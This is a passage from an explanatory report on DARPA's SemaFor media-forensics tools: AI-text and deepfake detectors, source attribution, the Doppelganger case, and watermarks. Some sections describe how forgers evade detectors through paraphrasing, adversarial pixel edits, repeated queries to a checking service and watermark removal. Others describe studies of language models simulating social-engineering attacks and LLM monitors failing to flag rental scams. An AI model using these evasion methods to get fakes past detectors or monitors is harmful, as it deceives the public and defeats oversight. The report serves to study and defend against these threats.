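The researchers built the timelines artificially, however, by joining human tweets about vaccines, climate change or Covid-19 to tweets from versions of GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, with exactly one change of author in each timeline. On a real account, the style might change just as abruptly when a new press officer takes over. The paper credits DARPA without naming a contract, but DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* lists Kitware as a contact for the program, as it does for ConDA.

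### Naming the source

After deciding that software wrote a text, an investigator may want to know which model wrote it. Researchers also call this attribution. Kumarage and Liu (2023), in *Neural Authorship Attribution*, had each of several language models write articles for 1,000 headlines from CNN and the *Washington Post*. They then measured 60 features of style and combined them with RoBERTa, a language model that represents the meaning of a text.

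The combined system separated articles by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from those by three openly available models with an F-score of about 99%. It also distinguished GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 about 95% of the time. The open models were harder to distinguish from each other, with scores of about 80% for Llama 1, 81% for GPT-NeoX and 92% for Llama 2. Articles by Llama 2, the newest of the three, were more like those by the OpenAI models. When it was the only open model in the test, the system's performance in separating the two groups fell by an average of 7.4%.

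Kumarage and Liu suggest that the type of model could reveal something about the people behind a campaign, since running an open model requires expertise and suitable computers. This is a weak clue, because companies also sell access to open models. A more basic limit is that the system must choose among the five models it knows, so it would attribute text from a secret model to one of them.

A tool in DARPA's catalogue for checking the claimed source of a news article has a similar limit. News websites compress their photographs in distinctive ways, and the tool uses the compression settings to assign an article to one of 30 sites. This works only if one of those sites published the article. Kitware says its own work on image compression helped expose the Russian Doppelganger campaign.

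### Rewording, false alarms and newer models

Forgers can use a second program to paraphrase a language model's text. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this in *J-Guard*. J-Guard is another Arizona State detector in DARPA's catalogue with Kitware as a contact. It looks for departures from the conventions of professional journalism, such as a long opening paragraph or a date in the wrong format, and combines these with a standard detector.

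| Detector | AUC on GPT-3.5 news articles | AUC after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.766 | 0.512 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, retrained on news | 0.925 | 0.759 |
| J-Guard | 0.934 | 0.843 |

DetectGPT did no better than chance on paraphrased text. J-Guard did better because rewording a sentence often leaves the article's structure unchanged. But the paraphrasing program was much weaker than the language models of 2026, and a forger who knew about J-Guard could ask a model for correct newspaper style.

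J-Guard relies on professional conventions, which creates a risk for honest writers. The researchers expect it to perform worse on articles by people who are not professional journalists, and they advise against using it to remove articles without a human decision. DetectGPT and similar programs look for text that a language model can easily predict. They could also mistake human work for a machine's, since people writing in a second language may prefer common words and simple sentences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn schools not to punish students on a detector's verdict alone.

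ConDA and J-Guard do not check whether an article is true, so even a correct result about whether a machine wrote it can mislead readers. Many people use language models to write accurate and harmless text, and a propagandist can write lies without one.

The catalogue's text tools were built for models up to GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems*, call it highly impractical to train another detector for every new model. Users can retrain ConDA, but they need samples of the new model's writing.

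Style remains a useful clue where such samples exist. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites work by Przystalski and colleagues in which classifiers reliably separated human from AI writing, even in short samples. It also cites Bisztray and colleagues, who identified with 95.4% accuracy which of five language models had written a piece of computer code. In that study, as in Kumarage and Liu's, the researchers knew the possible authors in advance, whereas an analyst looking at an anonymous article usually does not.

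## Release, use and effect on the misuse of AI

Some of the tools Kitware's team built are free to download. In March 2024, six months before SemaFor ended, DARPA opened its Analytic Catalog so that companies and outside researchers could build on the programme's software. DARPA's announcement, *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024), credits SemaFor and MediFor with "hundreds of analytics and methods", while the catalogue has 17 entries.

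Five of the catalogue entries list Kitware as a contact. Three are Arizona State's text tools: ConDA, J-Guard and the program that looks for a change of author in a Twitter timeline. They carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The other two are Michigan's image detector and Buffalo's face-swap detector. Their entries state no licence, so a company could not tell from the catalogue whether it may put the code in a product. Kitware probably contributed to a sixth tool, which matches news photographs to websites. Its entry names no contact, but Kitware's Basharat co-wrote the paper of the same name, *Source Attribution of Online News Images by Compression Analysis* (Albright, Menon and colleagues, 2021).

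Kitware said that it planned to add more tools. In August 2026, however, DARPA's catalogue was still dated 19 March 2024, five days after the announcement. It did not include SID, and it still listed the source code for four speech detectors from Purdue as coming "soon".

### After the programme ended

Along with the catalogue, DARPA started a series of public competitions called AI FORCE (AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations). In the first task, entrants had to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones, including real ones edited without AI. In another, they had to name the model that generated each image. Challenge 3 covered synthetic videos of people talking, and Challenge 4 covered synthetic speech.

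SemaFor ended in September 2024. In March 2025, DARPA announced that the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of UL Research Institutes, had agreed to take over AI FORCE and award research grants at conferences. DSRI has since sponsored competitions under the name SAFE, including the 2025 video challenge that Trapeznikov and colleagues describe. DSRI says another, on finding edits in images, accompanied a computer vision workshop in 2026.

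The organisers of the SAFE competition on synthetic speech used two of SemaFor's speech detectors to set its difficulty (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*). They chose recordings on which both detectors had a balanced accuracy of 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes a detector catches and the share of genuine recordings it accepts. The best entry, from the Politecnico di Milano, reached 87%, detecting 79% of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 5%.

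Its detection rate fell to 67% when the organisers compressed or otherwise processed the fakes. It fell to 39% when they disguised the fakes in ways that a forger could use without expertise: adding car noise or an echo, or playing them through a loudspeaker and recording the result.

DARPA also wanted companies to sell the technology. In May 2025, Aptima (2025) announced a contract from the agency's Commercial Strategy Office to "explore commercial pathways" for SemaFor's tools. Aptima calls itself the programme's test and evaluation lead, although DARPA originally chose PAR as evaluator. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that the work includes finding markets and building prototypes, and suggests newsrooms, social media companies and election officials as possible customers. Neither Aptima nor Biometric Update names a buyer.

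### Evidence of use

Kitware has put some of its forensic tools into VIGILANT, its software for government analysts of satellite images. Kitware's *The Geospatial Intelligence Symposium (GEOINT)*, a programme for a 2023 conference, describes how the company offered tools from five academic and industry partners through VIGILANT as part of its work on MediFor and SemaFor. In one example, three of the tools flagged an image with added clouds, which a forger might use to hide a building.

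The Air Force Research Laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency paid for VIGILANT's development. The government has unlimited rights to it, so agencies can use and modify it without buying a licence. Kitware does not say how many do, or whether the forensic tools have detected a forged satellite image outside a test.

There is no public evidence that any of the five agencies Kitware named as intended users adopted SID. DARPA said in March 2025 that it was transferring SemaFor's technology to the US government, but did not name the agencies receiving it. The five agencies could also receive Kitware's algorithms as part of Lockheed Martin's prototype, without the name SID. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that Lockheed Martin should finish its work on the prototype by October 2026, and that the last order brought the face value of its contract to $37.2 million.

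The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, was a likely user, but it closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its authority. In April 2025, the department closed the office that had replaced it.

### The Doppelganger claim

Kitware says its image algorithms were "instrumental in uncovering" Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that has imitated the websites of Western newspapers since 2022. This is the company's most specific claim that the tools worked outside the laboratory. The algorithms check news photographs by analysing their compression and looking for forensic watermarks.

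Compression settings could plausibly help detect a campaign like this, because each news site tends to have its own. If a page is presented as *Der Spiegel*'s but its photographs were compressed with settings that *Der Spiegel* never uses, somebody else probably made the page.

The published account of how investigators uncovered the campaign describes other evidence. EU DisinfoLab, a European non-profit, first exposed the operation in September 2022, according to its *Doppelganger hub*. Its technical partner, Qurium, explains the work in *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*. Qurium started with a few fake sites that German media had already noticed. The sites' security certificates revealed the hidden servers behind them, and a search for others with the same pattern turned up more than 50 domains. Videos on the sites contained Russian file names and clock settings from three time zones, one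 matching Irkutsk in Siberia.

Qurium mentions neither Kitware nor image compression. It found that the fake sites loaded some files directly from the real newspapers. If those files included photographs, the photographs would have had the right compression settings, and Kitware's method would have classified them as authentic.

Kitware says it helped with a later investigation but gives no date, partner or example. The government may not have made the investigation public. No independent confirmation of Kitware's claim has appeared.

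Exposure did not stop the campaign. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) found that it was still directing readers to imitations of *Le Parisien*, *Le Point* and *Welt*. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* describes a network of such sites that its operators designed to keep running.

### Which misuses the tools address

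The tools are best suited to fakes that depend on a false claim about where they came from. A person-of-interest model can test whether a video really shows a president, and source attribution can test whether an article comes from the newspaper whose logo it carries. Detectors of generated faces and text can help expose influence campaigns that invent supporters.

These tools are much less useful against true material that someone uses to mislead. According to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), Doppelganger's approach called for "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information". A campaign could spread genuine reports of crimes by refugees, with genuine photographs and accurate captions, and never mention that crime is falling. Every item would pass, because comparing a caption with its photograph cannot reveal that the campaign misleads by selecting what to report.

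Investigators can still detect such a campaign from how its accounts behave, even if every image is authentic. DFRLab plotted when Doppelganger's accounts posted and found different bots publishing the same sets of images at a steady pace for about 20 hours.

Detection also does little about harms that do not depend on fooling anyone. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. In a fraud, detection helps little if it comes after the victim has sent the money.

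### An analyst's load

If an agency checked 100,000 items, of which 1,000 were false, a detector that met SemaFor's final targets would raise 5,850 flags, and only about 15% of them would be correct. One analyst spending five minutes on each flag would need about 12 working weeks to review them all. The detector would also miss 100 of the fakes.

The best detectors in the two SAFE competitions would leave a similar or larger number of items. The table applies their measured rates to the same 100,000 items.

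| Detector and material | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaFor's final target | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Best speech detector, unaltered fakes | 790 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Best speech detector, disguised fakes | 390 | 7,920 | 5% |
| Best video detector, unaltered videos | 840 | 11,880 | 7% |
| Best video detector, processed videos | 660 | 17,820 | 4% |

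MediFor's software already gave each item an integrity score. Turek explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* that this let analysts start with the lowest-scoring items. But that order puts the most obvious fakes first, and these may include harmless items such as film trailers. Ranking by malice would move the trailers down the list.

Even an imperfect ranking could save a lot of work. Suppose 200 of the 900 flagged fakes are malicious, and software correctly classifies 85% of malicious items and 85% of all others. (This is a simplification, because DARPA's 85% target was for ranking.) The software would keep 170 of the malicious items and about 850 of the rest. The pile would shrink from 5,850 items to about 1,020, and one in six would be malicious instead of one in 29. However, the analyst would never see the other 30 malicious items.

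### Why intent is hard to infer

The same file can be used as a joke or to deceive people. A comedian might clone a president's voice to announce a surrender, and a hostile army might send the same recording to soldiers as news. The two uses differ in who sent the recording, to whom, and whether they said it was a joke, and the software may have none of this information.

Kitware says it has built tools that detect an article's agenda and the sentiment of social media posts on selected topics. Agenda and sentiment are weak evidence of malice, since an honest columnist has an agenda and a frightened person may sound angry. The company also says it is working on methods that go beyond "predefined intent categories", so its existing methods presumably choose from a fixed list of intents.

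The team later studied social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access, and this work provides a rare measurement of how well software infers intent. Kitware's *Defending Against Chat-Based Disinformation Threats* (2024) says that the company studied such attacks under SemaFor. Its staff wrote two papers on them with Columbia and Arizona State. The first was Ai, Kumarage and colleagues' *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (2024). The second, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues' *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), credits DARPA but gives no contract number.

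For the second paper, the researchers had one language model pose as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and chat with another that played the target. In 900 conversations, they told the first model to extract personal details, financial information or intellectual property. In another 450, it had the same role without the malicious goal. The researchers therefore knew the intent in every conversation.

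Existing detectors did badly. Llama 3, a small open model, was right 52% of the time with no examples, and a version of GPT-4o was right 67% of the time with two. The researchers' own system, SE-OmniGuard, reached 81%. It uses separate small models to examine the target's personality, the attacker's tactics and the information exchanged, and then a larger model to make the decision.

That is a real improvement, but SE-OmniGuard was tested only on simulated conversations, and it was given the target's personality and a fixed list of tactics, help it would rarely get in practice. Detectors also had more difficulty when the attacker had won some trust but had not yet obtained the information, which is when a warning would be most useful.

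*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), a study by another group, tested five language models as monitors of simulated conversations between renters and people offering homes, including 240 scams. None of the models openly endorsed an unsafe request, but the share of scams in which they told the renter to verify something, be careful or stop ranged from 0% to 96.3% across the models. Some models also warned for the wrong reason. A renter who is told that the landlord may be an impostor, when the actual problem is a false payment address, could check the landlord's identity and then pay the scammer.

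### Should detectors be public?

Publishing a detector also gives forgers a way to test their fakes. A forger can make many versions of a picture and post one that passes. If each version had an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

A forger with a copy of the detector's neural network can calculate which tiny changes to the pixels lower the detector's score. The forger could also train a new generator against the detector, much as the two networks in a GAN train against each other. The organisers of WACV's *SAFE 2026*, a workshop on media forensics, say research has shown that subtle changes can get fakes past detectors. DARPA says that forgers can often fool statistical detectors "with limited additional resources".

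Keeping the code secret helps only if forgers cannot use the detector either. Christodorescu and colleagues describe attacks that remove an image's watermark by repeatedly submitting altered copies to a checking service, without seeing its code. The same method could work against a detector with secret code and a public website. An agency can avoid this problem by running its detector privately, but then newsrooms cannot use it and outsiders cannot find its faults. Public access let Ren and colleagues test many detectors and show how badly they do on newer generators.

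The case for releasing the tools in the catalogue is stronger. A forger can already avoid a detector built for GANs or GPT-3.5 by using a newer generator, so publishing the detector tells forgers little that helps them. Publishing the exact detector and threshold that an agency relies on today would be riskier.

Researchers can also share results without sharing everything. NVIDIA held back StyleGAN3 until detectors were ready. In the SAFE competitions, entrants submitted their detectors through private repositories and the organisers kept the test media secret, but the best teams' results are public.

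### Watermarks and signed records

A detector has to find mistakes the forger left. Watermarks and signed provenance records avoid this difficulty because someone adds them deliberately when making or publishing the media.

Watermarks rarely cause false alarms, because a genuine photograph is unlikely to contain the hidden pattern. OpenAI's checker produced no false alarms in Ali's test. But watermarks can only help detect fakes from generators whose developers add them, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out.

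Forgers can also remove watermarks. Christodorescu and colleagues report that ordinary JPEG compression destroys many older, hand-designed watermarks. Developers can train newer ones to survive compression, but an attacker can add noise to the picture and use a diffusion model to remove it, which also removes faint watermarks. The paper also cites a proof by Zhang and colleagues that no watermark can resist every attack if the attacker can make small changes to the content and judge whether its quality is still good.

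Signed provenance records show which media is genuine, rather than detecting fakes. A camera or publisher attaches a record of where a file came from and how it was edited, then signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Readers' software can check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. This would be a better defence against Doppelganger than compression analysis, because a forger who copies *Der Spiegel*'s design and photographs cannot sign a new article with the magazine's key.

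Most genuine media has no signed record of its origin, and a website can strip the record from a file that has one. Aptima said in 2025 that tools and standards for showing where media comes from had yet to be adopted "at internet scale". Until they are, a missing signature gives almost no indication of whether a picture is fake, and analysts will need detectors for unsigned material. A valid signature also doesn't stop a propagandist from putting an authentic photograph beside a misleading article.
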